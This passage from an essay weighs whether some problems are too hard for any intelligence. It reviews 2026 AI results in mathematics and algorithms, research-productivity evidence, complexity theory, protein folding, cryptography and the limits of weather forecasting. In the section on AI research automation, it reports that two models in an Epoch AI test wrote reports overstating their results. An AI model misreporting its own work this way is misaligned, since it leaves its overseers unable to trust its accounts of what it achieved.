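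These look like human blind spots, and they follow a pattern. Several of the year's best-known results refuted a conjecture or produced an object that might not have existed. Mathematicians who believe a statement spend most of their time trying to prove it, so they can overlook a counterexample even when it isn't hard to find. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, called it the only interesting result that AI had produced autonomously so far. People had been able to use the technique all along but hadn't thought of it. Within a week of the result, according to The Decoder, they had adapted it to disprove another major conjecture.

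In August a research version of Claude that had been asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis produced a smaller advance on the zeta function. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Anthropic describes the result more modestly, as extending the reach of mathematicians' existing ideas. Both descriptions may be right, since most new ideas in mathematics extend old ones.

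Results in optimization from November show that solving a problem can also establish a limit. Linear programming means finding the best plan, such as the cheapest diet, when all the costs and constraints are simple sums. Known efficient methods took more steps when the numbers had more digits. Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released two AI results on 24 November. One was a "strongly polynomial" method, whose number of steps doesn't depend on the number of digits. The other was a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans form a many-sided solid in many dimensions, and the conjecture held that a short path along the edges joins any two of its corners. Since it is false, any method that moves along the edges will sometimes need a very long path, whether a person or an AI uses it.

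The minimum spanning tree problem is to connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total length. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked, simplified and clarified the result.

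In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for the same problem and proved that no method that works by comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor. But they couldn't work out how fast their method was. If the new method also works by comparing costs, as the classic version of the problem requires, then people had a method of the desired speed for 24 years without knowing it, because they lacked an argument showing it was that fast.

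Together, the mathematical results count heavily against the strong form of premise 1, at least for mathematics. Some famous problems needed a great deal of work, some needed a connection between distant subjects, and some had fairly simple answers that nobody had found. Nobody can yet say how many of the solved problems fall into each group, because people have properly understood only a few of the proofs.

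### Research without a quick check

Mathematics may be a misleading guide to other fields. Most research can't be checked as quickly as a formal proof, and the 2026 record in that research is much weaker.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested this directly by asking two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. Each model had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

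In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But if the gap persists, a system could prove theorems that no person has been able to prove and still be mediocre at science.

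None of these failures supports premise 1 by itself, because people had already done the work. If anything, they fit the selection-effect model with a fairly low r, which predicts that a new solver will do very well on some problems that people couldn't solve and fail on others that people can. But the failures do limit what anyone can infer from mathematics. Curing a disease is more like Epoch AI's task than like the Riemann hypothesis, since researchers have to choose what to measure, run slow experiments and judge whether a result means anything. So far in 2026, there has been no comparable test on problems of that kind.

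The results also show only what AI could do when they were produced. In May, Litt called the unit-distance disproof the one interesting result that AI had produced on its own. Six months later, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI might improve as fast at open-ended research, but it might also improve more slowly, because such research is harder to check automatically, and automatic checking helps to train these systems as well as test them.

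### The slowdown of science

Defenders of the absolute-hardness argument can cite a longer record outside mathematics, where science and technology seem to need more and more effort for the same progress. We would expect this if the remaining problems were approaching a limit that no solver could pass.

The standard evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They start from a simple identity:

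growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. The paper estimates that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. For the American economy as a whole, it finds that research productivity has halved about every 13 years. It finds similar declines in the productivity of medical research and of research on crop yields.

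Their measure uses percentage growth, so going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as going from ten billion to twenty billion. Counting added transistors instead would show that chip researchers had become vastly more productive. Percentages are still a reasonable choice for economists, because they also measure a steady rise in living standards as a percentage. But a falling percentage per researcher doesn't show that a field is near a ceiling. Chips improved more than a millionfold while research productivity was falling.

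Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves proposed one explanation, the complexity brake, in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they find that they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each step forward takes more effort than the last. Allen and Greaves used this to argue against forecasts of a rapid leap to superhuman AI. If the complexity is in the brain or the cell itself, it will slow any intelligence that studies it.

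In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that part of the slowdown occurs because each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add anything. Innovators can study for longer, or they can specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams. In his data, later American inventors were older at their first patent than earlier ones, moved between fields less often and worked in larger teams.

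Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2010) examines Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. Those at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at its beginning, and they did not make up for it by being more productive after early middle age. If a research career used to run from 25 to 65, an eight-year delay removes a fifth of it.

The complexity brake and the burden of knowledge are partly the same problem. The amount of knowledge needed to improve a chip depends on the chip, and any solver has to get that knowledge from somewhere. But each new engineer has to learn it again, while an AI company can copy a trained system. Specialization is a disadvantage for people mainly because no one can master every subject. Alpöge knew enough to see where the Riemann proof might come from but not enough to carry out some of its central steps,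 and Claude could work across all of the subjects involved. If the burden of knowledge accounts for much of the slowdown in mathematics, the successes of 2026 are less surprising.

The growing effort needed to make progress therefore measures difficulty relative to human researchers. It shows that the ideas people have yet to find are harder for them than the ones they have found. Some of that extra difficulty would surely remain for any solver, because easy discoveries come first in most fields and some research is slow for reasons unrelated to learning. A crop trial takes a growing season, and a study of whether a drug prevents dementia may have to follow patients for years. Jones's evidence shows that learning time is one cause of the slowdown, but it doesn't show how much of the slowdown would disappear for a solver that had already read everything.

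## Problems that need too many steps

Even a solver that had read everything would still have to compute, and some problems take more steps than any computer could carry out. Premise 2 of the absolute-hardness argument, that any difficulty that comes from the problem applies to every solver, looks strongest here because it rests on mathematics rather than psychology. But the argument works only if such problems are also common among the ones that matter and extra computing power brings only small gains on them.

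### Worst cases and typical cases

A travelling salesman has to visit each of n cities once and return home by the shortest route. With twenty cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. Cleverer methods avoid checking them all, but the best known method that works on every map still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, so each extra city roughly doubles the work.

Theorists usually study this as a yes-or-no question: is there a round trip no longer than a given distance? Anyone can check a "yes" by adding up the distances along a proposed route. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly when given a proposed solution, and P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without one. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Every question in P is also in NP. Nobody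 has proved whether the two classes are the same, though most researchers expect them to differ. Aaronson (2026) remarks that a proof of this was missing from the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, "surely not for lack of trying".

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. To prove that a route-finding problem is NP-hard, for example, theorists show how to turn any logic puzzle of a certain kind into a map that has a short enough route if and only if the puzzle has a solution. If P and NP differ, no fast method works on every map, but the maps on which a method fails may look nothing like a real country. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size, and implies nothing about the average case, meaning typical inputs drawn from some distribution.

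The gap between the worst case and the typical case can be very large even for simple tasks. Quicksort, a common method for putting a list in order, takes about n² steps on its worst inputs and about n × log n on typical ones. For a million items, that is about a trillion steps in the worst case and a few tens of millions in a typical one.

### The argument from complexity

Naam based his version of the argument on chemistry. He wrote that computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but computational chemistry was still hard. Modelling atoms exactly means solving the Schrödinger equation, which takes so much computation for more than a few electrons that "no one bothers". The fastest approximate methods take about n² steps and are also the least accurate. He said this was why protein folding, simulating drugs inside the body and designing new materials had taken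 decades of work.

Myhrvold's essay contrasted chess and Go, which machines had mastered, with running over rough terrain and reading body language, which he thought machines couldn't do for the foreseeable future. Gwern finds this self-defeating because Go is hard in exactly the technical sense that was supposed to protect human work. Even deciding who has won on a large enough board may be harder than any problem in NP. Myhrvold has since become more optimistic about machines. GeekWire reports that he said at an event for Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary that human-level AI would probably come but needed at least one more "miracle".

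In an early 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess as evidence of diminishing returns. Over more than 30 years, computing capacity and the quality of chess programs improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose only linearly. A player rated 100 Elo points above another should score about 64 per cent against them. Felten thought it very plausible that designing better machines would show the same pattern, and he regarded this as a question for complexity theory. But the linear rise partly reflects the Elo scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

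In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh pointed out more generally that even exponentially faster computers can't keep up with problems in which the number of steps grows faster still. Greater speed also doesn't help with questions that no program can answer.

Gwern's eight-step reconstruction connects these claims to the conclusion that AI will have only small long-term effects. Its five premises are:

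1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. A solver can complete such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best solver will therefore handle only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Handling slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

Premises 4 and 5 concern what better answers are worth. The first three are about computation, and each of them has problems.

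### What more computing power buys

Suppose that one solver has a million times as much computing power as another and uses the same method. If the work grows as n², the stronger solver can handle an input of size N, where N² = 10⁶ × n². So N is 1,000 times n. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, then 2^N = 10⁶ × 2ⁿ, and N is only n + 20. The results for other rates of growth, and for a trillion times as much power, are as follows:

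| Work grows as | A million times the power | A trillion times the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n² | inputs 1,000 times larger | inputs 1,000,000 times larger |
| n³ | inputs 100 times larger | inputs 10,000 times larger |
| n⁷ | inputs 7 times larger | inputs 52 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | inputs 20 units larger | inputs 40 units larger |

Naam's complaint about chemistry fits the n⁷ row well. One of the most trusted methods for calculating a molecule's energy takes about n⁷ steps, so a trillion times more computing power lets chemists use it on molecules only about 50 times larger. But premise 3 in Gwern's list depends on something like the bottom row, where a huge advantage in power adds only a fixed number of units.

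Even in the bottom row, the gain isn't always small. A person who checks one combination a second can try every combination of 11 yes-or-no choices in an hour. A computer that checks a billion a second can do the same for 41 choices. The 30 extra choices, which the theory predicts, are enough to go from planning a packing list to planning a small factory's weekly schedule.

The table also holds the method fixed, and a better method can help more than better hardware. In 3-SAT, the solver must set n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, so 10¹⁸ steps are enough for about 60 variables. A million times more hardware raises that to about 80. The best method known before 2026 took roughly 1.307ⁿ steps, which is still exponential, but it could handle about 155 variables on the original hardware.

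Complexity classes leave out such differences on purpose, because theorists want results that hold for every machine. They group methods by how the number of steps increases as inputs grow without limit, and they ignore constant factors, so two solvers using methods from the same class can differ by a factor of a billion in how long they take. The classes can also mislead anyone interested in inputs of a particular size. A method that takes n¹⁰ steps counts as fast and one that takes 1.01ⁿ steps counts as slow, but the second takes fewer steps for inputs of size 2 to about 9,000.

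Aaronson notes, in the passage that Gwern quotes, that P versus NP also can't show whether people or machines are better at solving problems, since any limit would plausibly apply to both. To overpower people, an AI system would need rules of thumb that work better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us, not a fast method for every problem in NP. A proof that P equals NP might speed up such a system but would not guarantee its success.

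### Easy inputs and near-optimal answers

On 18 March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives its length as 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69 units, or less than a hundredth of one per cent. It took until May 2004 to prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, and the whole computation used about 85 years of processing on a single computer of the time.

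The researchers proved their lower bound by relaxing the rules, for instance by letting a route use half of one road and half of another. Every real route is still allowed under the looser rules, so the shortest route they allow can't be longer than the shortest real one. The researchers then put rules back a few at a time, which raised the bound until it equalled the length of Helsgaun's route. This could take practically forever on some maps, but it usually doesn't on maps of real places.

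The same approach has since solved a problem with 85,900 points exactly. For that many points, a method that took 2ⁿ steps would need a number of steps more than 25,000 digits long. According to Gwern, by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Programs for logic problems like 3-SAT do similarly well on inputs that people care about. Gwern cites one that found a plan for a set of satellites by solving a formula with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time needed to write the formula.

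These successes count against premise 1 in Gwern's list, which treats a task as hard whenever its worst cases are. They don't extend to every problem. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October, implies that even rough answers to some problems are infeasible to find in the worst case. As Dana Moshkovitz describes it in a talk announcement on Aaronson's blog, the conjecture concerns a certain kind of system of simple equations with many variables. Even when some set of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 per cent is NP-hard.

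A solver can also change the problem. Gwern's examples include self-driving cars that measure distances with lasers because their vision is worse than people's, and warehouses with floor markers that let robots track their position at all times. These solutions don't make machine vision any easier, but the engineers wanted a car that avoids obstacles and a robot that fetches boxes, and general-purpose vision was only one way to get them.

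All this damages the absolute-hardness argument less than it may seem to, because people already have the software. A superintelligence could shorten the 1.9-million-city tour by at most 0.0474 per cent, so premise 3 of the argument, that a far more capable system would do only slightly better, is true of that tour. But it is true because people and their programs have nearly solved the problem, not because the problem is too hard for anyone.

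### Protein folding

Naam's own example, protein folding, has seen the biggest developments since he used it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. In 1998 two research teams proved that finding the fold with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid.

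Yet real proteins often fold in less than a second. Natural selection has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably, since a cell gets little use from one that doesn't. The proteins in living things are therefore very different from a random sample of chains, let alone the worst cases. So there was never a strong reason to think predicting their shapes had to be exponentially hard.

AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, made good predictions of this kind routine (Jumper et al., *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). It learned from the shapes of well over a hundred thousand proteins, which biologists had worked out by experiment over decades. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two links in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape, so that a change in one has to be matched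 by a change in the other. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in the position of the chain's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the chain folds. It does this without finding a fast method for the NP-hard version of the problem. It usually gives one fixed shape, though many proteins switch between several and some have stretches with no stable shape. It tends to do worse on proteins with few known relatives, and it was poor at predicting how a single mutation changes a protein. Simulating a drug's behaviour in the body, which Naam mentioned alongside protein folding, remains much harder because it involves thousands of kinds of molecule rather than one.

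Naam was right that the exact calculation is hopeless for ordinary computers, but he was wrong to treat it as the problem. Biologists wanted the protein's shape, which could be found with less computation. That method depended on known shapes from decades of laboratory work, which clever programming in 1960 could not have replaced. Under the working definition of absolute difficulty, that work counts as part of the effort required. Whether other problems in biology can be solved in the same way depends partly on whether anyone has collected comparable data.

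### Problems chosen to be hard

Most people who face an NP-hard problem hope that theirs is an easy case. Cryptographers instead look for problems that are hard for almost every key, because a cipher is useless if an attacker can read one message in a hundred. This makes cryptography the best argument that some problems are hard for any intelligence.

A 128-bit secret key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying all of them at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. A solver a million times faster would still need about ten million years, and the cipher's designers could cancel that advantage by adding 20 bits to the key. If guessing is the best possible attack, premise 3 holds almost perfectly.

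*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, generalizes from this case. It argues that any superintelligence would face hard problems everywhere, just as we do, and that engineers who worry about AI should build barriers out of such problems, as cryptographers do. It calls complexity theory an extremely strong mathematical foundation for this.

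Nobody has proved that guessing is the best attack on any cipher in common use. Proving that ciphers of this kind resist every fast attack would also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody has managed. Even a cipher based on an NP-hard problem can be insecure. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke it four years later. The cipher's lists had a hidden pattern that made the problem much easier to solve than it is for the hardest lists.

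In 2026, an AI system found a weakness of this general sort in HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic reported in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had taken 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had put it into use.

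Each bit of key strength doubles the number of steps in the best known attack, so halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts that number from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. No plausible gain in hardware would have helped attackers as much as this one idea did. Experts had assumed that any attack would need as many steps as their own best one, which is the mistake that premise 1 of the absolute-hardness argument can lead to. But the number of steps needed to attack HAWK presumably still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so larger keys could restore the lost strength, though they would make signatures slower and bulkier.

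As of early December 2026, nobody had announced a practical attack on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, or on the main quantum-resistant standards that the United States adopted in 2024. People have attacked AES for more than 25 years, and breaking it is probably as good an example as we have of a problem that is hard for any solver. The AI companies' silence is harder to interpret, because a company that broke an important system would have good reasons not to publish at once. Aaronson noticed that cryptography was conspicuously absent from OpenAI's October release, and heard from his sources that the companies had begun to test discreetly whether their newest models could break such systems.

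A strong cipher also can't protect a message that attackers can get in some other way. Gwern lists methods that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, has used, such as intercepting computers in the mail, stealing keys and planting weaknesses in software. He concludes that how hard the mathematics is often ranks among the least important factors in a system's security. Pebblebed's proposed barriers would have the same weakness, because an attacker could bypass the hard problem instead of solving it.

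### Barriers that were not there

Researchers who can't prove that a problem is hard often assume that it is and work out what follows. Two of the best-known such assumptions were disproved on 5 October 2026.

One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and searches inwards from both ends for two others that cancel it, which takes about n² steps. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. For n points, the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced savings too small to change either exponent, and many researchers assumed that neither could change.

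*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it.

The practical effect is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new method for 3SUM is faster than the old one by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that is

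(10⁹)^0.0008 = 10^0.0072 ≈ 1.017

so the saving is about 1.6 per cent. To halve the work, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. In practice the constant factors would almost certainly make the new method slower. A supposed barrier turned out not to exist, and the problem stayed almost as costly as before.

Both sides of the debate can use this result. A sceptic can point out that a solver that outdid every human expert gained less than 2 per cent. The other side can reply that first improvements are often small. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports several better ones within days. Nobody knows how low the exponent will go. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, known as matrices, takes n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered that exponent to about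 2.81 in the late 1960s, and by October 2026 it had fallen to 2.25.

People had most of the ideas needed to break the barrier but hadn't combined them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried a similar approach with a different set of algebraic identities, without success. Claude's algorithm builds on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Six weeks later, Chan and colleagues gave a solution for 3SUM that takes about five pages and adapts a technique already in the research literature. They add that in 2022 a researcher had circulated an unpublished note with some similar ideas. So the obstacle was not a lack of computing power, and the solution didn't require concepts beyond human reach.

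The episode also shows that evidence of a problem's hardness can be weaker than it looks. Researchers had linked hundreds of problems to these two by translation, so that a faster method for one would give a faster method for others. Nobody could speed up any of the linked problems, which seemed to support the assumptions strongly. When the new algorithm appeared, the same translations gave faster methods for other problems, including comparing two tree-shaped structures, which biologists do with RNA. Because the problems were linked, the earlier failures to speed them up were closer to a single piece of evidence than to many independent ones.

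Three weeks later AI refuted an even more important assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which is that any method for solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a disproof, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains the consequences. OpenAI's method takes about 2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps for n variables, where c is a constant. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, since the factor that multiplies n falls by less than a tenth between a thousand variables and a million. The result doesn't give a faster method for the travelling salesman problem, because translating a map into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The best method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

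For similar reasons, the result doesn't directly break existing encryption, as NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes. Writing a cipher with a 128-bit key as a 3-SAT problem takes many thousands of variables, so guessing the key will probably still be quicker than solving the 3-SAT problem. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expects almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated.

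### Limits that AI has proved

AI has also strengthened the case for premise 2 by proving that some problems are harder than people had hoped. One example is the exponent for multiplying n × n matrices. It can't be below 2, because every solver has to write down the n² numbers in the answer, and many experts were confident that the best methods could get arbitrarily close to 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constants, the school method takes about 10¹² multiplications, the optimistic experts hoped for 10⁸, and the true minimum is 10⁹.

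So within two months, experts learned that they had overestimated the difficulty of 3SUM and underestimated the difficulty of multiplying matrices. Able people had studied these simple, precisely stated problems for half a century, so guesses about messier problems, such as curing a disease, deserve even less trust.

Part of OpenAI's proof about matrices concerns an even more basic task, telling whether a list contains any duplicates. It shows that the number of simple logic gates a circuit needs for this task grows slightly faster than the length of the list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed this result, which OpenAI hadn't announced. Earlier proofs about general circuits for problems of this kind had shown only that the number of gates must grow in proportion to the length of the input, which is hardly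 more than the circuit needs to read it.

The day before the matrix result, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a conjecture from the late 1970s known as VP ≠ VNP, which theorists regard as a warm-up for P versus NP. It compares two quantities calculated from an n-by-n matrix, the determinant and the permanent. Each is a sum of products, with one product for every way of picking n numbers so that each row and each column supplies exactly one. Some of the determinant's terms have minus signs, which allows shortcuts, so a computer needs only about n³ steps to calculate it. The permanent's terms all have plus signs, and Aaronson explains that, according to Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows at least as fast as e to the power (log n)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent. For any solver that works by adding and multiplying, that number eventually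 exceeds every fixed power of n.

The limit is absolute but very low. If the constant is 1, computing the permanent of a matrix with 1,000 rows must take at least about half a million operations, which is fewer than the matrix has entries. The best known method takes around 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The true number could be anywhere between those two, and the gap between the proven minimum and the best known method is about as wide for most of the problems that people call intractable.

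## Problems that lack the needed information

Theorists can prove only weak limits on how many steps most problems need, but when information is missing, they can sometimes prove that no intelligence could solve the problem. Suppose someone encrypts a six-letter word by shifting each letter by its own random, secret amount, and never uses those six shifts again. For any coded word, one set of shifts gives ATTACK as the original and another gives DEFEND. All 308,915,776 possible sets are equally likely, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the word except its length. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that no amount of thought or computing power can break this cipher, called the one-time pad.

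Premise 2 of the absolute-hardness argument holds here, since the one-time pad stops every solver equally. But the proof assumes that nobody reuses the shifts. In the 1940s Soviet officials printed some pages of their pads twice, which let American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages. Few other problems come with a proof that the information is missing, so when a solver fails, it often can't tell whether the information is absent or is there in a form it hasn't noticed.

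### How errors grow

The best-studied case of missing information is chaos. A chaotic system is one in which small errors about the present grow exponentially. If a forecaster's error at the start is d, then after a time t it is about

error = d × exp(k × t)

where k measures how fast the system amplifies errors. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for t gives the horizon, which is how far ahead a useful prediction can reach:

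horizon = (1/k) × ln(tolerance / d)

Because of the logarithm, ln, even large improvements in measurement extend the horizon by relatively little. Suppose errors in temperature double every two days, so that k is about 0.35 per day. If forecasters know today's temperatures to within 0.1 degrees, and a forecast is worthless once it is wrong by 3.2 degrees, the error has to double five times and the horizon is ten days. Instruments a thousand times better allow about ten more doublings, which add about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20.

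*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this on a simple system, a position x that changes every second to x² − 1.9. Starting from 0.5, x goes to −1.65, then to about 0.82, and keeps jumping around without ever repeating. If x is in metres and the measured starting position is off by one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, predictions fail after about 49 seconds. A measurement a million times finer extends that to 74 seconds. Even with a measurement at the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest that physics allows, predictions last only about three times as long as with the one-ångström error. In an example with three bodies moving under gravity, the same improvement in precision made predictions last 5.6 times as long.

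The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. But the observer in the paper knows the system's equation exactly, so only better measurements can improve its predictions. People who forecast real systems usually know the equations only roughly, and learning them more accurately might improve forecasts more than better instruments would.

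In the formula, the horizon can be as long as we like if d is small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may be false for flows with features of many sizes, such as the atmosphere. Errors about small features grow faster than errors about large ones, so each extra level of detail extends the horizon by less than the one before. For example, suppose that errors about features 1,000 kilometres across take five days to ruin a forecast, and that each time the size halves, the extra time gained is 0.63 times the previous gain, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. Measuring features of every size, however small, then gives a horizon of

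5 + (5 × 0.63) + (5 × 0.63²) + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Perfect knowledge of everything smaller than about a kilometre would account for only two hours of the total. If Lorenz was right, no intelligence could get past such a limit by measuring more finely.

### The two-week limit

Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early simulation of the atmosphere. Later estimates are similar or slightly longer. One 2019 estimate is that starting conditions ten times more accurate than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Lorenz's 1969 model is weaker evidence for any exact figure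 because, as Lorenz later acknowledged, it leaves out processes that matter in the real atmosphere.

AI weather models offer a new way to test the limit. Traditional models calculate the weather from the laws of physics, while AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere some hours ahead. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions in an AI model called GraphCast to make its forecasts match the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in starting conditions, and they reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set that they tuned for longer, forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

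Vonich and Hakim take this as evidence that large-scale weather is predictable for at least a month. But they chose the starting conditions using the weather the model was supposed to predict, so the forecasts contained information that no forecaster has in advance. Forecasts tuned only to the first 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, roughly what we would expect from an ordinary forecast that began on day 14. Many of the adjustments also seem to have corrected GraphCast's own faults. In four-day forecasts, they reduced its error by 62 per cent, but the same starting conditions reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 per cent. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in time to use them.

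*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI models failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. If the real atmosphere amplifies such errors and the models don't, experiments with the models can't show that the limit doesn't exist. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors may matter less to large-scale weather than meteorologists have thought.

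Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation. The data that AI models learn from leave out small, fast features such as individual gusts. The models learn the average effect of these features on large weather systems without simulating them, and so avoid the errors that grow fastest. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version stays skilful for 9.3 days, but the 1-hour version, which follows fast changes more closely, lasts only 2.0 days. (Part of the difference may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with a small error of its own.)

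This explains how AI models can forecast well without removing the limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that the forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, which practically never occurs because the atmosphere has so many possible states. Modern AI models instead learn general rules, some of which carry over from one region to another, and 40 years of data are enough. The old estimate applied to only one method, and as a limit on all solvers it would have been too high by a factor of more than 10²⁸.

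The models still can't learn what the data don't contain. As *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) points out, errors in the starting conditions destroy the link between today's measurements and the weather several weeks later. A model trained to predict one directly from the other has almost nothing to learn from, however large it is.

### Hurricanes

AI has greatly improved forecasts within the two-week limit. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It equates this gain with about a decade of progress in meteorology. The US National Hurricane Center now uses the model alongside others.

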